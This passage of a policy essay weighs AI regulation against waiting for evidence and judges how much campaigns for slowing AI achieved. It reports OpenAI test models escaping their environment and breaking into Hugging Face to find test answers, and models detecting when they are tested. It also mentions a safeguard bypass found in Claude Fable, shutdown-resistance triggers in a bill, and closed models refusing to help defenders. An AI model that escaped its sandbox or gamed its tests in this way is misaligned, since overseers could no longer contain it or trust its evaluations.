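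Critics could object that the paperwork burdens developers and leads to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to do much of it. They argue that if the information later persuades a legislature to regulate more heavily, the system has worked as it should. They say less about who would read the reports. A risk assessment also depends on the tests behind it, and models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

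That last problem weakens the usual reason for waiting, that evidence improves with time. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release had become harder over the previous year. A government that waits for more test results may therefore have less reason to trust them.

AI is also changing faster than experts can describe it. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain why they published an update to the 2025 report without waiting for the next edition. The 2026 edition, which used evidence from before December 2025, concluded that current systems couldn't yet cause a loss of control, in which nobody has a clear way to regain control of an AI. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came closer to a loss of control than most legislators had planned for, though it didn't meet that definition.

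The two sides support some of the same policies. Narayanan and Kapoor also want incident reports, transparency and whistleblower protection, and they call rules that monitor how AI is used and how it fails "evidence-seeking policies". Yet in May 2026 they still couldn't point to concrete federal action on the measures both sides support, and the federal government had been waiting for evidence while doing little to collect it.

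Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests a way to decide which risks to address now. For severe harms, it rules out waiting until the evidence is conclusive. Google DeepMind would defer work on a risk only if it expects to foresee the risk early enough to prepare. A government could use the same test, but it would need its own forecast of when a danger might arrive, because a developer benefits from an optimistic one.

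### Trial rules and powers in reserve

Good risk management usually takes decades to develop. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that this counts against two popular proposals, halting AI until risk management is mature and postponing regulation until then. He recommends developing safety rules the way technology companies develop products, by releasing an early version, finding its flaws and revising it often.

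Karnofsky's model was the *if-then commitment*, a company's promise to take certain precautions if its AI reaches a certain capability. Early commitments were vague, and the companies labeled them preliminary. He thought critics should worry less about this lack of rigor and more about how often companies revised the commitments and whether they resolved the open questions.

Such commitments did spread. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of them into law. OpenAI's framework also led the company to halt training for two weeks in August 2026.

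But companies can also weaken their promises, as OpenAI has reserved the right to do if a rival is less careful. Frequent revision works better when someone other than the developer has to approve the changes. A legislature could get the same benefit by passing a law that expires on a fixed date and reviewing it beforehand, which would also keep a law prompted by a false alarm from becoming permanent.

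Governments can also prepare to slow AI down before deciding whether to do so. Amodei's proposal to let them block models above a capability threshold would be one way to prepare, and the tools that employees of frontier developers requested in their open letter would be another.

Preparation is valuable because it saves time. Suppose researchers confirm a danger that carries a 10% chance each year of causing $990 billion in lasting harm. If Congress then takes two years to pass a law, the expected loss during that delay is about $188 billion. An agency that already had the power to respond, and could use it within a week, would reduce the expected loss to about $2 billion. With such an agency in place, the government could wait for better evidence at much lower risk.

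However, officials can also misuse a power held in reserve. Its safety depends on what evidence they must show, how quickly someone else reviews their order, and when the order expires. The events of June 2026 showed what can happen when a government acts without these safeguards.

### California's year of waiting

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier AI developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later.

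| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety plans** | Developers write a plan, follow it and hire outside auditors | Large developers publish a plan and follow it |
| **Dangerous models** | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties | No ban on release |
| **Shutdown** | Developers must be able to shut a model down fully | No such requirement |
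| **Incidents** | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or sooner if lives are in immediate danger |
| **Whistleblowers** | Protected | Protected |

Casper and colleagues quote Newsom's veto message, in which he demanded an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". He also objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although a smaller one might be just as dangerous in a sensitive use. After the veto, he asked a group of experts to advise the state. Their report recommended more transparency, and SB 53 largely followed that advice.

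Part of the veto was defensible under the distinction Casper and colleagues draw. The ban on releasing dangerous models was a substantive rule, and it would have depended on tests that were not very reliable. Their argument doesn't justify delaying the rest of the bill, because the state could have started collecting safety plans and incident reports a year earlier without deciding how dangerous the models were.

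No AI system caused mass casualties during that year, so the wait seems to have done little direct harm. But it meant losing a year of records from a period when models were improving quickly. The wait was longer for outside audits and the shutdown requirement, which SB 53 left out. In July 2026 a member of Congress was still proposing a federal law requiring developers to be able to shut down their models.

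Pressing for the stronger bill in 2024 had a drawback too. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the fight over it brought together people who doubted the risk of catastrophe. In their experience, many of the scholars among them objected mainly because they thought the government was exceeding its authority by acting on premises they didn't share. A process rule would have required those critics to accept much less.

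### The block on Claude Fable

The Trump administration acted much faster in June 2026. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It also gave selected organizations Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to defend their software. Three days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using them. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it turned the models off for everyone.

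The government based its order on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models*, Anthropic complained that officials had given it only "verbal evidence". Two days before the order, the company had called for government power to block models that pose unacceptable risks, but it objected that this order didn't follow fair and fact-based principles.

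Officials seem to have misjudged the *marginal risk*, which is the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same weaknesses as Fable. In the one case where Fable showed how an attacker could exploit a weakness, every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also describes the reported abilities as well below the state of the art.

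On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

The order's main fault was that it prevented little harm, rather than that it came quickly. The government reversed it within three weeks, and a restriction that short can be reasonable on weak evidence if it prevents a serious harm. But attackers could get the same help from other models, so blocking Fable removed very little of the danger Amazon had reported. By the earlier formula, a rule that prevents almost no harm isn't worthwhile even if the danger is certain. Officials could have run the same test on older models and learned within a few days that they gave the same help.

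Some of the harm continued after the block ended. The new filter stops harmless requests during ordinary programming more often than before, and CyberScoop expects it to make Fable harder to use for defending software. The order may also make companies less willing to tell the government about weaknesses in one another's models if a report can shut down a product overnight.

The choice of legal tool added to the damage. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable* notes that governments usually apply export controls to physical goods, such as advanced chips. A rule about nationality made sense for a shipment but not for an online service with users around the world. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He pointed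 out that the same bureau that stopped Fable was allowing sales of powerful AI chips to China.

The order met all three of Kapoor and Narayanan's tests for an extraordinary intervention. It restricted people before any harm had occurred, burdened a company and its customers instead of attackers, and bypassed the normal rulemaking process. They think each of these raises the standard of justification a government should meet.

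There were some benefits. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that the company hopes to avoid more delays by settling security concerns before release. Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared scale for rating the severity of ways around a model's safeguards. With such a scale, officials might have recognized the Amazon finding as minor.

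In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Liron Shapira, who campaigns for a pause, calls the ban's execution a "clown show" but welcomes what he sees as a larger benefit, proof that the government can stop a frontier model. The order did prove that, but not that officials can choose the right model to stop. A second mistaken order would make a justified one harder to defend. The first order also stopped only customers' access, so it was weak evidence that a government could halt training or research.

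### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. The models left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. They were looking for the answers to the test. Clubic's *Les États-Unis veulent pouvoir couper une IA jugée hors de contrôle* reports that the intrusion took place over one weekend and that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 events from it.

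People disagree about what the incident showed. Thubron reports in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill* that some skeptics blamed careless engineering and others suspected a publicity stunt. Thierer told Reason that the system had mostly done what its developers directed it to do. Even if OpenAI was careless, a leading developer failed to contain its own models during a test of how dangerous they were. That is a reason to regulate how companies run such tests, whatever caused the models to act as they did.

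OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) reports that Lieu argued companies had no legal duty to keep a way to shut down their own systems, and that he cited Fable and Mythos as well as the break-in. That week, Congress was considering a three-year block on state AI rules.

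The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for defying an order.

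Thubron lists several events that could lead to an order: a model resists shutdown, hides its actions from monitors, causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, or pursues an unintended goal outside controlled testing. The break-in would probably have met the last condition. A programming assistant that deleted the wrong files might also meet it, unless the agency that writes the detailed rules sets a minimum level of harm.

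The shutdown power would probably not have stopped this break-in, because the break-in was over in a weekend and officials would first have had to learn about it, consult one another and issue an order. The power could be more effective against a model that kept causing harm for weeks while it remained on its developer's computers. Once someone has copied a model's weights, ordering the developer to shut it down no longer stops every copy.

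A duty to report incidents would be more useful after an event like this one. OpenAI disclosed the break-in without such a duty, but another company might not. California's law may not be enough, since it generally requires companies to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Casper and colleagues had proposed incident reports and documented shutdown procedures 17 months before the break-in. These measures might not have prevented it, but they would have given investigators better records and Congress more evidence than one company's account.

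Reason called the bill a hasty reaction to one incident, which is partly fair. Its sponsors introduced it before OpenAI and Hugging Face had finished investigating, and they left important definitions for later. But the case for requiring that a dangerous system can be turned off doesn't depend much on what the investigation finds. A power to order a shutdown needs more care, because officials could repeat the mistake they made with Fable. The bill lets a company appeal within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the appeal. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring officials to put their evidence in writing, compare the model with others already available, and renew the order every few weeks.

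The response to the break-in also showed a drawback of earlier caution. Clubic reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack, Western companies' closed models couldn't help because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face used an open Chinese model on its own computers instead. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that restrictions on dangerous uses can weaken the people who have to respond to an attack. Developers could avoid some of this problem by arranging access for verified defenders before the next emergency.

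## Judging what public campaigns for caution have changed

The AI Kill Switch Act followed an incident, but campaigners for caution hope to persuade companies and governments to act before the next one. To judge whether a campaign has worked, an observer needs to know what it asked for, what policy followed, what else happened at the time, and whether decision-makers cited it.

A policy that comes soon after a campaign is weak evidence that the campaign influenced it. In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published a letter about the pace of AI a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. A government that acted in August could have been responding to either. Timing is more useful for ruling influence out. The July letter can't have prompted the federal government's framework for reviewing frontier models, because Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter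 re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) links the framework to an executive order of June 2.

### The 2023 letter for a six-month pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training models stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. No leading lab paused, and no government required a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter and then built up his own frontier developer, xAI.

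Politicians did begin to talk about the danger. *Big bang, low bar* notes that existential risk from AI came up in the White House and 10 Downing Street before Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The letter got a lot of press and may have helped, but so may ChatGPT, which was only a few months old. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a rival one-sentence statement calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed that one. Nobody can say which of these got politicians talking, so the letter's supporters can claim at most a share of the credit.

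### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

FLI's next big appeal, in October 2025, called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would not cover ordinary AI, and it would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it.

The organizers sought signatories from across the political spectrum. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, two evangelical leaders, Prince Harry, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, counted 32,214 signatures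 soon after the launch.

The administration was hostile to the idea before the statement appeared. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, whose publisher receives money from FLI, reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had recently dismissed existential risk from AI. In February 2026 Kratsios led the American delegation to an AI summit in India. His remarks there covered "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The leading companies continued their work. No government has adopted the prohibition, and no policy since then can be traced to the statement.

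### The July 2026 letter from employees

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked for much less. Its signers wanted the US government to back work with other countries on the technology and institutions they would need to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) came from inside the AI industry, though Musk's company was notably absent. The signers include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Amodei and several other Anthropic founders. Mowshowitz quotes a tally, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, that puts the signers at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff.

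Gold reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment on the letter and Google didn't immediately respond. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, but their endorsements are poor evidence that it changed either company's mind. Anthropic pointed out that its own research, published a month earlier, had concluded that such tools were needed. OpenAI wrote that pacing might be necessary "at some point in the future".

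The letter's most visible effect was on vocabulary. In his September essay, Amodei calls his plan "pacing the frontier" and links the phrase to the letter's website, and Altman used nearly the same words in reply. Since Amodei had signed the letter, this suggests the letter gave people who already agreed a common term for what they wanted.

The international effort hasn't happened. According to Finance.ua's *Білий дім створив робочу групу для вивчення ризиків та можливостей ШІ*, Trump said in the autumn he did not intend to work with China's leader, Xi Jinping, on AI. American officials could still develop tools with allies, but without China those tools would not relieve the competitive pressure the signers described.

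### Amodei's call in September 2026

On September 12, Amodei went further than the letter and wrote, without cosigners, that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His plan has three steps. Frontier developers first give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries then agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

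Amodei's rivals responded within days. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Hassabis saw in the essay the "right path forward". Altman also agreed and promised that OpenAI would adopt the evaluators. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, quotes Altman calling the commitment "a great idea, and we will do the same". OpenAI's promise is the best-documented effect of any of the four appeals, because Altman made the decision and named the proposal he was copying. The effect is limited, however, since OpenAI, like Anthropic, has so far given its evaluators less than full access.

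The essay may have brought forward an announcement that was coming anyway. Two Anthropic researchers had resigned in the preceding weeks with public warnings about safety. Altman had already suggested in July that companies might have to slow down, and he said that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks.

Amodei also had an advantage over petitioners, because he runs a frontier developer and could take the first step himself. Anthropic later took another such step by postponing its next model. The steps that depend on other people have made little progress. Trump rejected a slowdown, and the companies still compete fiercely. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* notes that when the essay appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to dominate the market before selling shares to the public.

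### What the White House accord answers

Seventeen days after the essay, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, during training and afterwards. They also guard against models hacking into systems.
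2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

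The signatories have since accepted deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will implement the controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and its board committee will aim to have met. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be much harder to tell whether the auditor is any good because the accord, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor.

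| Appeal | What it asked for | What the accord provides |
|---|---|---|
| **2023 letter** | A six-month pause in training the strongest models | Nothing |
| **2025 Statement** | A prohibition until superintelligence is safe and the public accepts it | Nothing |
| **July 2026 letter** | An international effort to build tools for pacing | Audits at six American companies, which a pacing agreement could later use |
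| **Amodei's essay** | Embedded evaluators, then shared limits on progress, then global coordination | An outside auditor, without a promise of employee-like access or any limit on progress |

The accord adopts part of Amodei's first step but leaves out the slowdown, so a company could meet every deadline and still train its next model as fast as before.

It is hard to say how much credit the appeals deserve even for that. The clause about hacking closely matches the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed, and none of the four appeals had asked for it specifically. AI had also become an issue in an approaching election. The appeals probably made it easier for the companies to sign, since their leaders had just said publicly that outside checks were a good idea.

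In October Trump set up a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The task force has 120 days to report on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the task force's charter also proposes examining whether AI labs should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches. UA.News' *President Trump’s task force to commission report on AI risks* reports that the group didn't discuss new laws or regulations at its first meeting.

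### What the public wants

FLI released a poll along with its 2025 statement. In it, 30% of American adults thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Campaigners often quote the combined figure of 64%. On regulation, 73% wanted strong rules and 5% supported unregulated development.

A campaign group chose those questions, so it is useful to compare them with polls by news organizations: Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), and an Associated Press-NORC poll in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Two older polls for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation, appear in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* and Vox's *AI that’s smarter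 than humans?*

| Date | Sponsor | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | AI Policy Institute | 1,001 voters | Slow AI down or speed it up? | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| September 2023 | AI Policy Institute | 1,118 voters | Should regulation actively prevent superintelligence? | 63% yes |
| October 2025 | FLI | US adults | Should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 30% never, 34% only once it is safe |
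| December 2025 | Fox News | 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| September 2026 | CBS News | 2,051 adults | Should AI development slow down or stop? | Slow down; very few would stop it completely |
| October 2026 | Associated Press and NORC | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |

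The two figures of 64% match by coincidence. FLI asked about superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet, while the Associated Press asked about the speed of existing AI. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, overstated the institute's result when he said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He counted everyone who didn't choose unregulated development, including about 22% who didn't choose strong regulation either and may have no firm view.

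These polls don't show that campaigners persuaded the public. Support for preventing superintelligence was 63% in 2023 and 64% in 2025, but the questions were worded differently, and a sample of 1,118 has a margin of error of about three points. Most people already supported prevention well before the 2025 statement. We don't know whether the 2023 letter helped create that majority, because both of the older polls came a few months after it. Worry about AI has grown somewhat since then. Fox found 63% of voters extremely or very worried in December 2025, up seven points in two years.

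The polls show less support for a pause than for pacing. CBS found that most Americans think the United States has to develop AI faster than China, and a pause by the United States alone would put that goal at risk. But when Fox asked voters to choose between care and speed, four in five chose care. The Associated Press poll suggests the same order of priorities. About eight in ten respondents said it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

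A politician who agrees with the majority won't necessarily act. People can want a slower pace and still vote based on other issues, and about four in ten trust neither party on AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, a group that studies public opinion on AI, in which existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group.

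### Whether warnings of extinction change minds

Critics of the campaigns have long argued that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday because AI poses risks today. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested that claim in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants saw news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate harms, or stressed its benefits.

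The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms. Throughout, they were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. In an account by the University of Zurich (2025), Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks doesn't *automatically* take attention away from present ones.

The experiments measured what individuals worry about after reading headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out in its review of the evidence that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. A legislature may have time for only one AI bill, for example, and a foundation has only one budget. This institutional version of the objection matters most for policy, and nobody has tested it.

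People may also become more worried without doing more about it. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a British research group, ran a randomized trial in which 3,467 adults read about different AI harms. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an index of how willing people were to act after reading about each harm. Environmental damage scored highest at 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships scored 38, and human extinction scored lowest at 14. The trial measured some behavior as well as intentions, since more than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

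Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise more concern than extinction does. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect extinction with anything in their own lives.

The forum post finds the same pattern in protests. About 300 people joined PauseAI's march in London in February 2026, the group's largest ever, while a petition against a data center in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures. The comparison is a bit unfair, because signing a petition takes less effort than marching, and FLI's statement got 32,214 signatures. But the Pennsylvania campaign ended the project. By the post's figures, local opposition across the United States blocked or delayed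 $130 billion of data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Those campaigners mostly want lower electricity bills and less noise, and a developer can build elsewhere, so the resulting delay to dangerous AI could be very small.

A warning of extinction may work better on people who have time to hear the whole argument. According to the same post, the campaign group ControlAI, with a team of three, used this warning to win public support for AI safety measures from more than 100 British parliamentarians. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a book talk at Harvard and found that newcomers to the subject changed their views most. This is only weak evidence, because the people surveyed had chosen to attend and there was no comparison group. A campaign aimed at legislators could reasonably lead with extinction even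 if one aimed at voters shouldn't.

### What campaigning can cost

Katja Grace takes the view that involving the public is not very dangerous. Her critics can point to at least four kinds of harm.

**Discredited warnings.** The 2023 letter called for a pause on models stronger than GPT-4. Developers built many such models, and no catastrophe followed. Mowshowitz declined to sign the letter but welcomed it at the time, and he now says welcoming it was a mistake. He thinks it weakened the one-sentence statement that followed in May, and that opponents have used it for years to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, including people who never wanted that pause. Amodei's essay carries a similar risk. He warns that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. If nothing like that has happened by September 2027, opponents will quote the warning,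 even if precautions prevented it.

If caution became one party's cause, the other might oppose it for that reason, as happened with climate policy in the United States. There are early signs of a split. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told the Associated Press that AI is developing too fast. CBS, however, found that views on AI don't closely follow party. Recruiting signatories from both parties, as FLI did, is one of the few ways a campaign can help keep it that way.

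**Violence.** On April 10, 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He had written online about existential risk and reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack "unequivocally". Transformer argues that organized politics gives angry people something better to do, and that decades of dire warnings about the climate haven't produced the violence one might expect. Both points are plausible, but neither rules out another attack. Campaigners have some control over the risk through their language. In an earlier case, the Center for AI Safety parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after clips surfaced in which he called burning down the labs the "proper reaction" to the AI race.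 Sherman said he regretted the wording.

Warning that AI could become enormously powerful also encourages the race to build it. Transformer reports that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought the danger to a wide readership, was part of the motivation for founding OpenAI. If so, this could be the most harmful side effect of the campaigns for caution.

On balance, the record supports Grace, except on violence. The public already favors care and doesn't want to stop AI altogether, so there is little sign of the panic some insiders fear. The worst side effect on the list came from alarming a few rich and capable people, which can happen without any public campaign. The damage from the 2023 letter came from what it asked for and when, and a public letter with a different request and timing could have avoided it.

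Another worry is that a mass movement would win the wrong policies. The commentator Anton Leicht argues in Transformer's article that popular causes, such as bans on new data centers, often make poor policy, and that a movement that takes up everyone's complaints could lose sight of existential risk. He would rather protect the experts' credibility. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and will listen to whichever groups turn up. Leicht's worry applies mostly to a ban or a threshold, which works only if the details are right. It applies less to a duty to report incidents, which is simple enough for a mass movement to demand without making the policy worse.

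### Why asking for the means won signatures

Dean Ball, a policy writer, attacked the 2025 statement as counterproductive. He argued that enforcing it would take a global body with dangerous powers, and he couldn't see how existing research would continue if developers had to prove safety first. Nine months later, by then at OpenAI, Ball signed the July letter. He wrote that he didn't know whether or when slowing AI down might be necessary, but that failing to plan how to do it would be negligent.

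Ball's two answers show what changing the request achieved, since someone can want the means to slow AI development without believing that it should slow down now. Mowshowitz adds that the letter avoided the words "pause" and "slowdown", which already had a history, and didn't spell out the worst dangers, so people who disagreed about those dangers could all sign. The letter also suited employees of competing companies, because tools for slowing the whole frontier would also apply to their rivals.

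The same thing had happened in 2023, when the heads of three leading labs signed a one-sentence statement about extinction that required nothing of them. None of this proves that a request for a pause would have failed in July 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face had just frightened many of the same people. Six weeks later Amodei was asking for an actual slowdown, though in 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense.

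The signers were misunderstood despite the wording. CNN described them in a headline as "calling for a slowdown" and began its report by saying that they had urged the government to slow AI's pace. They therefore faced some of the controversy of a stronger request that they hadn't made.

A mild request is also easy to endorse and then ignore. The July letter doesn't name a tool, an agency or a date, so nobody can tell whether the government has refused the request or just hasn't started on it. A campaign could be more specific and still keep most of the same signatories. For instance, it could ask for a named agency to develop a working method of verifying what a data center is training, with a deadline for the first trial.

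## Judging what campaigns against slowing down have changed

Opponents of slowing down AI also lobby Congress and pay for election advertising. They argue that delay costs lives, that China would win the AI race, and that safety rules protect the companies already in front. Many of them have money at stake, and they accuse the companies that warn about AI of the same thing.

### Delay costs lives

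Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm a16z, made this argument most bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths, which he called "a form of murder". The argument is strongest as a complaint about which deaths people notice. When a dangerous product kills someone, officials hear about it, but nobody can name the patients who died because a cure came late. An official who responds only to the visible deaths will be too cautious.

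The earlier estimate of deaths from a delay supports that complaint. But Andreessen didn't weigh those deaths against the ones that haste might cause. He listed "existential risk" as one of the names used by what he saw as a long campaign against technology.

Bostrom does weigh them, which makes him a more persuasive ally for opponents of delay. Andreessen's firm published an interview with him in November 2026. Some of the press had already simplified his argument. Exame's *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (2026) concluded from his paper that a launch would be mathematically justified even with a 96% chance of destroying humanity. That is true only if the alternative is never to launch. Bostrom's timing formula favors waiting at the same initial risk if safety work removes 10% of the risk each year. Launching at once would then give people 56 years of life on average, while waiting about fifteen and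 a half years would give them about 785. Exame did explain that the paper doesn't recommend an immediate launch, but the percentage is easier to repeat.

Critics of a global ban can fairly quote Bostrom, because he would hurry towards AGI and worries about long or open-ended prohibitions. But it would be unfair to quote him against a company that holds back a finished system to test it, because he also favors a pause of months or years once a dangerous system is ready, and he rather likes the idea of a leading developer using up its lead time on safety work.

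### China would win

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's adviser on AI until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology. In September he told CBS News that "if we just pause all development, they will race ahead", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. This is a serious objection to an American pause without China, and its strength depends on the size of the American lead and the chance of a verified deal. It is weaker against Amodei's plan, which slows development without stopping it.

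A day earlier, Sacks had told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down on their own. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so they need nobody's permission, and that the easiest way not to build superintelligence is for the two companies to agree not to build it. But a voluntary slowdown would give Chinese developers just as much time as a compulsory one, so Sacks must have some reason other than competition with China for opposing a law.

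Anyone who relies on the China argument should also want to keep the best chips away from Chinese developers. The administration's record is mixed. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None of the approved chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. Still, a government that put the race above everything else would be unlikely to have approved the sales.

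### Rules protect the leaders

Sacks's main objection to a law is *regulatory capture*, in which companies gain control of the officials who are supposed to regulate them. The commentator Erick Erickson gives a good historical example in *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (Townhall, 2026). The Civil Aeronautics Board, which once regulated American airlines, approved no new major carriers in 40 years.

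In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He made the same charge against Amodei's proposed legislation at the end of November 2026. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now build.

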